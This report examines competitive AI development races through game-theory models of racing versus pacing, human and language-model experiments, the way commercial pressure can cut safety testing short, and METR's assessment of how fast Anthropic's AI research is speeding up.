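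A firm's profit grows at rate *a* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *b* with its rival's, where *a* is larger than *b*. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. For example, let *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.2, *r* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.5. If one firm races for a year while the other pauses, the racer's profit rises by 35% and the other's falls by 18%. If both race for a year, each firm's profit rises by about 11%.

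Without the risk of disaster, then, both firms would be better off if both raced. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, mutual defection hurts both players in every round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which racing has the same advantage. In each round, players earn 2 each if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe. Over the whole race, they can expect 59 each if both are safe, or 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster if both are unsafe. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%.

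### What racing and pacing are worth

A firm that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two tied firms race until they reach the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader does whatever is most profitable given that the follower is racing.

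For simplicity, suppose the hazard is the same at every level above the threshold and the two firms start tied at the threshold. If both pace, they run no risk and their profits grow by *g*(*a* − *b*), or 5% a year. Each firm is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)), which is 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Each firm is then worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + hazard).

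| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Chance of disaster within ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14.3 | 18% |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 39% |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | 55% |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 86% |

Mutual racing and mutual pacing are worth the same to each firm when the hazard is (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), which is 5% here. Below that level both firms prefer mutual racing, even though a disaster is certain to happen eventually. Coordination between the firms has not failed, because each gets the outcome it prefers. People outside the firms lose, but the calculation does not include their losses.

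### Why wanting restraint is not enough

At a hazard of 8%, both firms would be better off if both paced than if both raced. But if one firm is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, it will race too. If it paced alone, it would earn less and the hazard would still be 8%, because the rival would push the frontier past the threshold anyway. Pacing alone is worth 3.6 to the firm, compared with 7.7 for racing. The same reasoning applies to its rival, so mutual racing is an equilibrium.

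Mutual pacing is also an equilibrium at 8%, because each firm expects the other to pace as long as it does so itself. A firm that breaks away gains an advantage only until its rival responds, and then both are in a race neither wanted.

A second cutoff applies when one firm is ahead. A leader at the threshold can avoid the hazard by slowing to speed *g*, even if its rival keeps racing, at least until the rival catches up. Slowing down reduces the leader's growth by (1 − *g*)*a*, or 15% a year. If the hazard is above 15%, the leader is better off slowing down even if its rival never does. The cutoff for joint pacing is lower because slowing down together also reduces the damage each firm suffers from its rival's progress by (1 − *g*)*b*, or 10% a year.

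Fudenberg and Koh combine the two cutoffs into three cases.

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 5% | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 15% | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises as capability moves further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

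Even in the top case, where the hazard is 20%, the theorem excludes racing in all circumstances but not every equilibrium in which firms sometimes race. A tied firm that was certain its rival would always race would race too, because it could not lower the frontier by slowing down. But a high hazard makes that certainty unreasonable, because if the firm did slow down, its rival would be in the lead and would then have a good reason to slow down as well.

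At a hazard of 8% in this model, pacing is the best response to a rival that will pace until someone races, so universal acceleration is not the only equilibrium. Dasdan claims that it is, even when actors choose how much to invest and not just whether to race, because extra investment brings an advantage as long as competitors are advancing. His reason is correct at this hazard, since racing is the best response to a rival that always races.

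### Threats, and what they can support

In the equilibria above, firms look only at their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms remember what happened earlier, which allows a strategy called a grim trigger. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and if either breaks away, both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*, this threat sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The threat is credible without a court or regulator because racing is itself an equilibrium at those hazards, so carrying out the threat is in a firm's own interest.

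Below the 5% cutoff, threats cannot sustain permanent pacing, because a firm can always secure the value of mutual racing by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove the stronger result that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome when firms care little about the future. In the example, that result would require the discount rate and the hazard to add up to more than 130% a year. With more ordinary numbers, partial restraint remains possible at low hazards.

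Cooperation between firms can also make the world less safe, because firms that coordinate for profit will not necessarily choose the safest option. Fudenberg and Koh show that the same kind of threat can get firms to take turns, with one racing while the other waits. In the example, this works at any hazard from 5% up to 15%. Each firm earns more than it would from pacing, because its profit grows fastest when it advances and its rival stands still. But taking turns moves the frontier past the safety threshold, which creates a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

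### Late starts and large leads

Firms that follow the pacing strategy still race if capabilities are too far ahead of safety when they start. Suppose two tied firms are already above the threshold when they consider a pause. While they wait for safety to catch up, they lose growth and the hazard continues. They will pause only if the wait is short enough, and otherwise they race forever. The longest wait they will accept is about 11 months at a hazard of 6%, about 2.3 years at 8%, and a little over five years at 20%.

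In a more extreme version of this problem in the July paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that remains dangerous after development stops, with no safety threshold that eventually catches up with it. Whether firms hold back then depends on how fast the danger grows, so a severe but steady hazard cannot stop the race. Firms that already expect a disaster have little future profit left to protect, so they lose little by adding to the danger.

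A large lead also makes pacing harder. The leader has to let its rival catch up, and at a hazard of 8% it will do so only if its lead is less than about a year and a half of full-speed development. Otherwise it prefers to race and stay ahead. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a larger lead allowed more caution, because precautions there used up only part of the lead, while a leader that paces here eventually loses all of it to a rival that keeps racing.

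A small difference in payoff can be enough for a leader to reject a slowdown. In an example from the September paper that uses different numbers, a leader that slows down and then resumes racing, against a rival that races throughout, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. It would get 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it rejects the slowdown over a difference of about 1.5%.

### When safety research is nearly as fast

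Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%. With a constant hazard, the racing equilibrium disappears as *g* approaches 1.

But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* is to 1. When safety advances almost as fast as development, a racing firm pulls away from the threshold very slowly, so the hazard grows very slowly too. By pacing, the firm would give up little growth but also prevent little danger, and both amounts shrink as *g* approaches 1. With the numbers above, racing remains an equilibrium in this limit if each unit of capability above the threshold adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the yearly hazard. Whether faster safety research would end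 the race therefore depends on whether the danger appears suddenly or builds up gradually.

The discount rate also matters if the hazard builds up gradually. More patient firms are then more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the higher hazards later in a race. With a constant hazard, the discount rate affects neither cutoff.

All of these results assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but AI companies do a good deal of safety research themselves. If one company's research protects its rival equally well, each has a reason to let the other pay for it. And if safety research depends on more capable AI systems, a pause would have to last longer than it does in the model, and firms would be less willing to start one.

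### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

The argument so far assumes that each firm can see immediately what the other is doing. In practice, AI companies have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that rivals see a new capability only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret during that lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both are now moving at full speed.

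Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can last at any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the two cutoffs, it can last only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 1.0 years at a hazard of 6%, 3.1 years at 8% and 9.6 years at 12%.

The lag also affects how much the firms must trust each other to choose pacing when both equilibria exist. Suppose the hazard is 8% and each firm can either pace until it sees its rival racing and then race too, or race from the start.

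| Lag | Both pace | Racing against a firm that paces | Pacing against a firm that races | Both race | Confidence in the rival that makes pacing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | Any |
| 6 months | 10 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | Above 22% |
| 1 year | 10 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 | Above 39% |
| 2 years | 10 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.7 | Above 68% |
| 3 years | 10 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 7.7 | Above 96% |

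If a firm can see its rival's progress without a lag, it risks nothing by trying to pace first, because it can respond as soon as the rival races. With a lag of three years, pacing is still an equilibrium, but a firm would need to be almost certain that its rival would also pace before trying it. Two companies that both prefer restraint could therefore end up racing mainly because each sees the other's progress too late.

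The July paper examines a similar problem in which stopping is permanent. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of capability. If they find out slowly enough, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, the firms race forever in every equilibrium.

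Faster news does not always help in that model. In one of the paper's examples, racing firms can expect a disaster after one period on average. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop.

- If news of a stop takes three periods on average, the firms can still agree to stop at the same time.
- If it takes one period, every equilibrium is an endless race. Each firm would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, because it now has less time to wait.
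- If it takes half a period, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a rival that is willing to stop will soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an arrangement that depends on simultaneous action, unless it comes with more trust.

The September model probably understates the problem with hidden capabilities. It assumes that an AI system produces neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. But a company can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, and a disaster could begin inside the company. Secret progress would therefore be more valuable and more dangerous than the September model allows. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's systems and staff, could shorten or remove the lag.

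### When firms disagree about the danger

Both firms in the September model know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagreed, the less worried firm could decide the outcome, as in the earlier two-developer game. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 2% and the other believes it is 8%. The less worried firm expects at least 14.3 from racing, whatever its rival does, and 10 from pacing, so its rival cannot deter it by threatening to race.

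The more worried firm then cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down, so it races and expects 7.7, where mutual pacing would have given it 10. Greater fear would not change its choice. If it believed the hazard was 20%, it would expect 4 from racing alongside its rival and only 2.5 from pacing alone.

Firms can disagree about the hazard and still pace. If they estimate it at 6% and 12%, both prefer pacing, and the threat of a race can hold both of them to it. Pacing depends on whether the lower estimate is above the cutoff. Evidence that raised it from 2% to 4% would not make pacing possible, but a further rise to 6% would. A warning shot could therefore help more than Tan's model implies, provided it convinced the least worried developer. Even then, the firms would have to move from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one.

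Each firm also has to know that the other is worried. A rival that believes the hazard is negligible behaves much like the July paper's rival that never stops, so two worried firms could still race endlessly if each doubted that the other was worried.

Developers disagree about how large the risk is. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is not zero, and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. These statements concern the total chance of a catastrophe, while the cutoffs are yearly rates, so the two cannot be compared directly.

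As in the earlier two-developer game, the race in the post's model becomes an assurance game once a catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough. A 10% chance is enough if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. A developer that put the chance at 2% would have to consider a catastrophe 49 times as bad. The post argues that once both sides are past this point, an agreement needs verification and assurance more than enforcement.

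Firms' values matter in the September model too. Fudenberg and Koh assume a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about society's losses. In the example, a firm that believed the hazard was 2% would still prefer mutual pacing if it counted a disaster as an extra loss of more than about 36 years of its current profits.

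Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questioned the common view that it is incredibly hard to coordinate on not building more dangerous AI. She pointed out that four of the people apparently caught in the arms race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Her doubt is reasonable if the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, where the firms can escape the race by changing what they expect of each other. A handful of executives who can talk to one another might manage that.

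But each additional developer makes it more likely that at least one will think the hazard is low. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of putting the hazard above the lower cutoff, the chance that all of them do so is 64% with two developers and 33% with five. The September results cover only two firms. In the July paper, Fudenberg and Koh say their argument for stopping extends to more firms, provided all are rational and can see immediately when any of them stops.

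## How people and language models behave in experimental races

In the models described so far, developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (July 2026), reports an experiment that tested how people behave in a race.

### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired each with a stranger. Each player acted as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more per round than Safe, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe rival. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.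 The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings from the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing those earnings. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, faced this risk, so a loser kept their earnings from the rounds however often they had chosen Unsafe.

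All players had passed a comprehension test and could see their own risk on screen in every round. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The results supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting data. They had expected people to choose Unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and they had expected attitudes to risk, which they measured by having each person pick a gamble, to predict how people played.

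| Cap on the risk | Expected earnings each if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings each if both always choose Unsafe | Share of actual choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Under the 90% cap, two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn almost nine times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, but people still chose Unsafe 56% of the time. If players could only choose Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout, the race would be an assurance game at both higher caps. Knowing the danger was not enough to bring about mutual restraint. But 56% is close to what random choice would produce, and with £2 at stake some players may not have thought hard about their choices.

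The comparison with the 10% cap is weak evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han added that cap after seeing their first results. A direct comparison shows significantly more Unsafe play under it than under either of the others (one figure caption in the paper reverses the direction), but the difference is not significant in the regressions, which control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The mix of nationalities also differed between groups, with South Africans making up 69% of participants under the 10% cap and 23% under the 60% cap.

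### How players responded to each other

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data using logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe). They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

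In the full model, the odds that a player chooses Unsafe are 1.83 times as high if the opponent chose Unsafe in the previous round than if the opponent chose Safe (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe choice by the opponent would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one.

The full model also has interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another, so the figure of 1.83 applies only to a player who chose Safe in the previous round and is roughly level in the race. For a player who chose Unsafe, the interaction adds 0.400 to the coefficient, which raises the figure to 2.7, although this addition is not significant at the 5% level. A simpler model without interactions gives a single figure of 2.3.

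The interactions matter even more for the effect of a player's position in the race. If both players have just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% (p = 0.048), and each step behind raises them by 34%. Adding the coefficients for the other cases gives different effects.

| Choices in the previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe when level, relative to the first row | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
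|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | −26% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 1.83 | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 0.82 | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | 2.26 | +23% |

Falling behind is associated with more Unsafe play mainly when both players have just chosen Safe. After players choose Unsafe themselves, they are more likely to choose it again if they are ahead. In the simpler model, position has no significant effect. These results therefore don't fully support the paper's title, which states that falling behind drives unsafe development.

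The rules of the game could also explain part of the pattern. A player who expects to lose need not fear a setback and earns more in every round by choosing Unsafe. A real company in second place would still have to fear one, because its system could cause a disaster even if a rival is ahead.

Players who began with Unsafe had 24% higher odds of choosing it in later rounds, though this result also falls short of the 5% significance level in the full model. The higher odds may simply mean that some people were inclined to take risks in this game from the start.

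Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression gives weaker support for the effect of the opponent's choice. It allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, and the coefficient falls from 0.607 to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than players' responses to the previous move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations and do not isolate the causal effect of one round's choice on the next.

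### Strategies that spread by imitation

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, a simulated population in which each player follows a fixed strategy. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own and occasionally switch at random, so successful strategies become common.

The model builds on *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020), which considered three strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, and Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's previous choice. Suppose the race is short, the prize is much larger than the earnings in each round, and Unsafe development is *s* times as fast as Safe. The population as a whole does better with Safe development if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, but imitation leads it to safe strategies only if the risk is above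 1 − 1/(3*s*).

At the speed used in the experiment, *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, everyone would be better off if everyone were safe, but the population ends up unsafe. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize and a larger group is more likely to include one. In a very long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize, and safe strategies do much better.

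Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, because many of their participants began with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent. This strategy starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent. If players strongly favour whatever earns more, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe under the 10% cap, Conditionally Antisocial Safe under the 60% cap, and Conditionally Safe under the 90% cap.

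Conditionally Safe does well under the 90% cap partly because the loser of a race can earn more than the winner. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player using Conditionally Safe stays half a step behind for the whole race and never faces a setback. In a race of average length, that player can expect to earn 16.6 units, while the winner can expect only 11.8 because of the 90% chance of losing everything.

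Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this model in *Humans Are More Diverse*. With strong imitation, their reconstruction predicts 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% Unsafe play under the three caps. People's behaviour in the experiment changed far less from cap to cap. To match it more closely, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation so weak that a player comparing two strategies would switch to one earning 10 units more only 52.5% of the time. Because switching is then nearly random, the match is poor evidence that people were following these four strategies.

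### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 follow-up by Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, is mainly about language models. Seven models played the two-player race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini Flash models.

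People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. The human players produced all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but more than half of its sequences matched none of the patterns.

Some models responded to the risk far more than people did. As the cap rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini 3 Flash went from choosing Unsafe every time to choosing it 54% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing it to almost never. Claude Opus 5's choices at those two caps also give a pair the highest payoff. But two copies of the same model have an advantage that competing companies lack, because they can coordinate without trust by responding to the same instructions in the same way.

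The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the players. Describing a company's executive as highly willing to take risks, instead of highly cautious, raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models tested for this. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played with more companies, in 180 races altogether.

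| Companies | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Earnings per round if all choose Safe | Earnings per round if all choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of companies grew. The payoffs also changed, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret. With five companies, each loses money in every round if they all choose Safe. Pham and colleagues also did not run matching two-player races. Their results therefore cannot test Han and colleagues' prediction that safety is harder to sustain with more competitors.

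In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers described its executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suggest this is because a company that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. The human experiment has the same problem, because the players' own earlier choices determined who was ahead.

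It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models may well do better, but a plausible series of moves does not prove that they understood the game.

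### From players to developers

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, and no comparison group faced the same risks alone. Some people might have taken the faster option even without a rival, so we cannot tell how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

The harm in the game was also private, whereas the harm people fear most from advanced AI would affect everyone. Players had no direct reason to care whether their opponent was safe, because the opponent's setback did not affect them. Shared harm would give them a reason, but each player's own caution would also protect them less. Han and colleagues found that sharing the harm made little difference in their short races, where a careful player who loses the race has little left for the harm to take away, but made unsafe play more common in long races.

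The players were individuals who spent about twenty minutes on the study. They couldn't talk, make promises or sign an agreement, any of which might have helped pairs in which both players would have preferred Safe. But they saw each other's choices after every round, while AI companies can keep progress secret for months. The experiment therefore leaves out some means of coordination and some obstacles to it, and its percentages are no guide to how often a company would cut corners.

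The tendency to respond in kind is more likely to carry over to AI developers. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people often do the same in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so the pattern is not limited to this game. Players were also more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so. If developers behave similarly, one company's haste could make others hurry too, but visible restraint could also encourage others to hold back.

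Role-playing games include some of what the experiment leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, run by academics since 2019, participants play government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) quotes the designers' finding that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms", and that the firms often give safety a lower priority internally than they claim to governments. This finding comes from observing many sessions, not from a controlled experiment. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) adds that players, most of them from the United States and Europe, are more comfortable playing Western companies than Chinese ones, and that players who perform a role confidently do not necessarily portray it accurately. Players may therefore race partly because they think an AI executive would.

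## How rivalry reaches decisions inside a company

A real company has no single player who chooses between Safe and Unsafe. Sales staff, finance teams, researchers and executives each see a different part of the competition, and safety often enters their discussions as a question about dates. Suppose that a rival releases a better programming model in March, while a company plans to release its own in June after eight weeks of safety tests. The pressure could reach those tests in five steps:

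1. Customers start trying the rival's model, and the sales team expects to lose some of them.
2. The finance team lowers its revenue forecast, which makes it harder to pay for computing power and attract investors.
3. Researchers get job offers from the company that now appears to be ahead.
4. The executives bring the release forward to May.
5. Training cannot go any faster, so the company cuts the tests to four weeks or postpones a safeguard until after the release.

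Any of these steps can fail. Customers may stay, investors may be patient, and executives may drop a feature instead of a test. Some of the most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

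### Money that depends on the next model

AI companies pay for future models with revenue and investment that depend on their current ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd estimated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for more computing power, which leads to better models and more revenue.

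Growth this fast makes delay expensive. If a company's revenue grows tenfold a year, a delay that pushes all later growth back by three months leaves revenue at any later date 44% lower than it would have been. With 3.5-fold growth, the loss is 27%. The real loss could be smaller, because existing models keep selling during a delay, or larger, if customers leave for good.

Spending commitments can turn slower growth into a threat to a company's survival. Suppose a company with yearly revenue of 100 expects to reach 1,000 in a year, and agrees to pay 500 a year for computing power from then on. If growth runs three months behind schedule, revenue will be about 560 when the payments begin. If it runs four months behind, revenue will be about 460, too little to cover the bill. New investors could make up the difference, but they are more likely to do so if the company still seems to be among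 the leading developers.

Anthropic was planning to go public in November 2026, in what could be the biggest initial public offering ever, according to an Associated Press story published by NDTV as *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Public shareholders can sell on the day a company announces a delay. They also have reason to want caution, because a serious accident could wipe out much of the value of their shares. But they see revenue every quarter and notice the effects of a shortened test only if something goes wrong.

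### Customers and staff

Todd thinks AI companies probably charge less than their models are worth to customers because they compete fiercely with open-source models, which anyone can download and run. A company can charge well above its costs only for what those models cannot yet do, so it has to keep improving its own models to protect its margin. This pressure would continue even if the few leading companies trusted one another completely.

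However, a reputation for caution does not seem to drive customers away. Anthropic's employees signed the July statement in larger numbers than any other company's, and its revenue was growing faster than OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that customers reward safety, because they may prefer Anthropic's products for other reasons. It also doesn't show that customers would wait three extra months for a company to finish its tests.

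Employees can also push a company in either direction. Researchers may want to work wherever the best models are, partly because those models help with their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. But a researcher who believes even part of the estimate has a reason not to join a company with weaker models.

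However, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked in July for ways to pace development. A company that openly weakened its safeguards might lose some of them. Their departure would hurt the company most if a few people account for much of its progress.

Companies also compete to hire the people who assess them. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

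### How tests lose time

Tests are easy to shorten because the last weeks usually find the fewest flaws. Suppose each week of testing finds a fifth of the flaws that remain. Then 17% of the original flaws remain undiscovered after eight weeks, 41% after four, and 80% after one. The eighth week finds only about 4% of the original flaws, so dropping it can seem reasonable when a rival is about to release. If the company drops another week each time this happens, it can end up with a test so weak that nobody would have approved it at the start.

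The manager who makes this choice can estimate how many sales a week's delay would lose, but nobody can predict how much harm an undiscovered flaw would do. If the flaw caused a disaster, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training until it had adequate protections in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that a unilateral promise to stop is meaningless if competitors push ahead, according to Coinlive. His explanation is direct evidence that competition influenced a safety policy on future pauses, but it does not show that Anthropic shortened any test.

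Testing can also fall behind development even when no one shortens it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, at intervals of roughly one to two months, according to The Indian Express. An outside assessment that takes eleven weeks may therefore be out of date by the time it ends. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the danger from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier.

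### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

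METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
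| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own published figure, for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

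METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but was substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

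For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. The researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although they saw early signs that this might change soon. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, whether from algorithms, data or computing power. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

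Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, but considerable disagreement remained. A clear acceleration was surprising because Anthropic's earlier progress had relied on rapid growth in computing power, and METR expected further improvements to become harder to find.

METR said its estimate may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. METR said the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

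Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

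The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

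KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR judged Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic understated its progress even though a company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate it. It could have wanted to protect information from rivals or to avoid declaring that it had reached its own threshold, or its staff may simply have been unsure.

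### Small leads and what a month is worth

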